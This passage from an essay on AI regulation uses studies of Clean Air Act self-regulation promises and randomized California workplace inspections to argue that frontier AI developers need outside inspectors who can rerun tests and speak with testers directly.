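The AI laws mostly let companies regulate themselves under their own safety frameworks. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when companies follow through on commitments to regulate themselves. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations.

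Plants were more likely to keep their promise to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were much less likely to keep it. Self-regulation therefore worked worst for the plants that most needed to improve, and Short and Toffel concluded that it couldn't replace ordinary enforcement.

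The frontier developers made their promises in Seoul before any regulator had threatened them, which this evidence suggests is a good sign. But regulators have watched them far less closely than they watch chemical plants. California's officials mostly read summaries and don't routinely visit the people who run the tests.

Researchers usually have trouble measuring the effect of workplace inspections because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident, where injuries would probably fall even without an inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, avoided this problem because California's workplace safety agency had chosen some of its inspections at random. They compared 409 workplaces inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection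 but weren't inspected.

Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

Both groups had to obey the same safety rules, so the difference came from the inspection. This is unusually strong evidence that checking makes a rule more effective. It is less clear how far this finding applies to AI. A workplace inspector knows what a missing machine guard looks like, while an inspector at an AI company may be looking for an ability nobody has seen in a model before.

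### What an outsider can check

The clearest difference between the failures and the successes is how much someone outside the product team could verify.

| Case | What people checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | City staff read audits that employers had chosen to publish | Few audits appeared, and staff missed most of the problems in them |
| Google's privacy assessment | The assessor relied mainly on Google's statements | The report contained little independent evidence |
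| Diversity committees and staff | The company counted who became a manager | More women and Black people became managers |
| Clean Air Act promises | Regulators watched some plants and their competitors closely | Those plants were more likely to keep their promises |
| California's safety inspections | Inspectors visited workplaces | Injuries fell by 9.4% |

These cases also differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it gives legislators some idea of what to try. An inspector at an AI developer could choose a few launches at random, rerun some of the tests and speak to the testers without their managers present. If the inspector got a much more dangerous result than the company had reported, the company could not hide the difference with documentation. An engineer who distrusted a passing score could also tell the inspector, who could repeat the test.

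A law works better if companies can't easily decide that it doesn't apply to them. California's thresholds for computing power and revenue are much harder to dispute than how much weight a recruiter gives a score, although officials still need access to the figures. The state's rule on models that a company uses "extensively" internally leaves more room for argument than a threshold based on the number of users or the hours the model runs would.

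The law could also make an executive responsible for serious warnings that nobody has investigated by launch day. The executive might then discourage testers from filing warnings, so inspectors would need to hear from testers directly. The law could encourage candour by reducing penalties for companies that find and correct their own failures, as the clean air programme did, and keeping the heaviest penalties for companies that hide them. This would give a company's lawyers a reason to want engineers' warnings in writing.

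Regulators can't measure success at AI companies as directly as they can in a factory. Workplace injuries are common enough to count, and Levine and colleagues compared 818 workplaces. There are only a few frontier developers, and the worst accidents may never happen or may happen only once. Inspectors will have to judge whether a developer's precautions would prevent an accident that has never happened, so they will need enough technical skill to disagree with the people who wrote the report.
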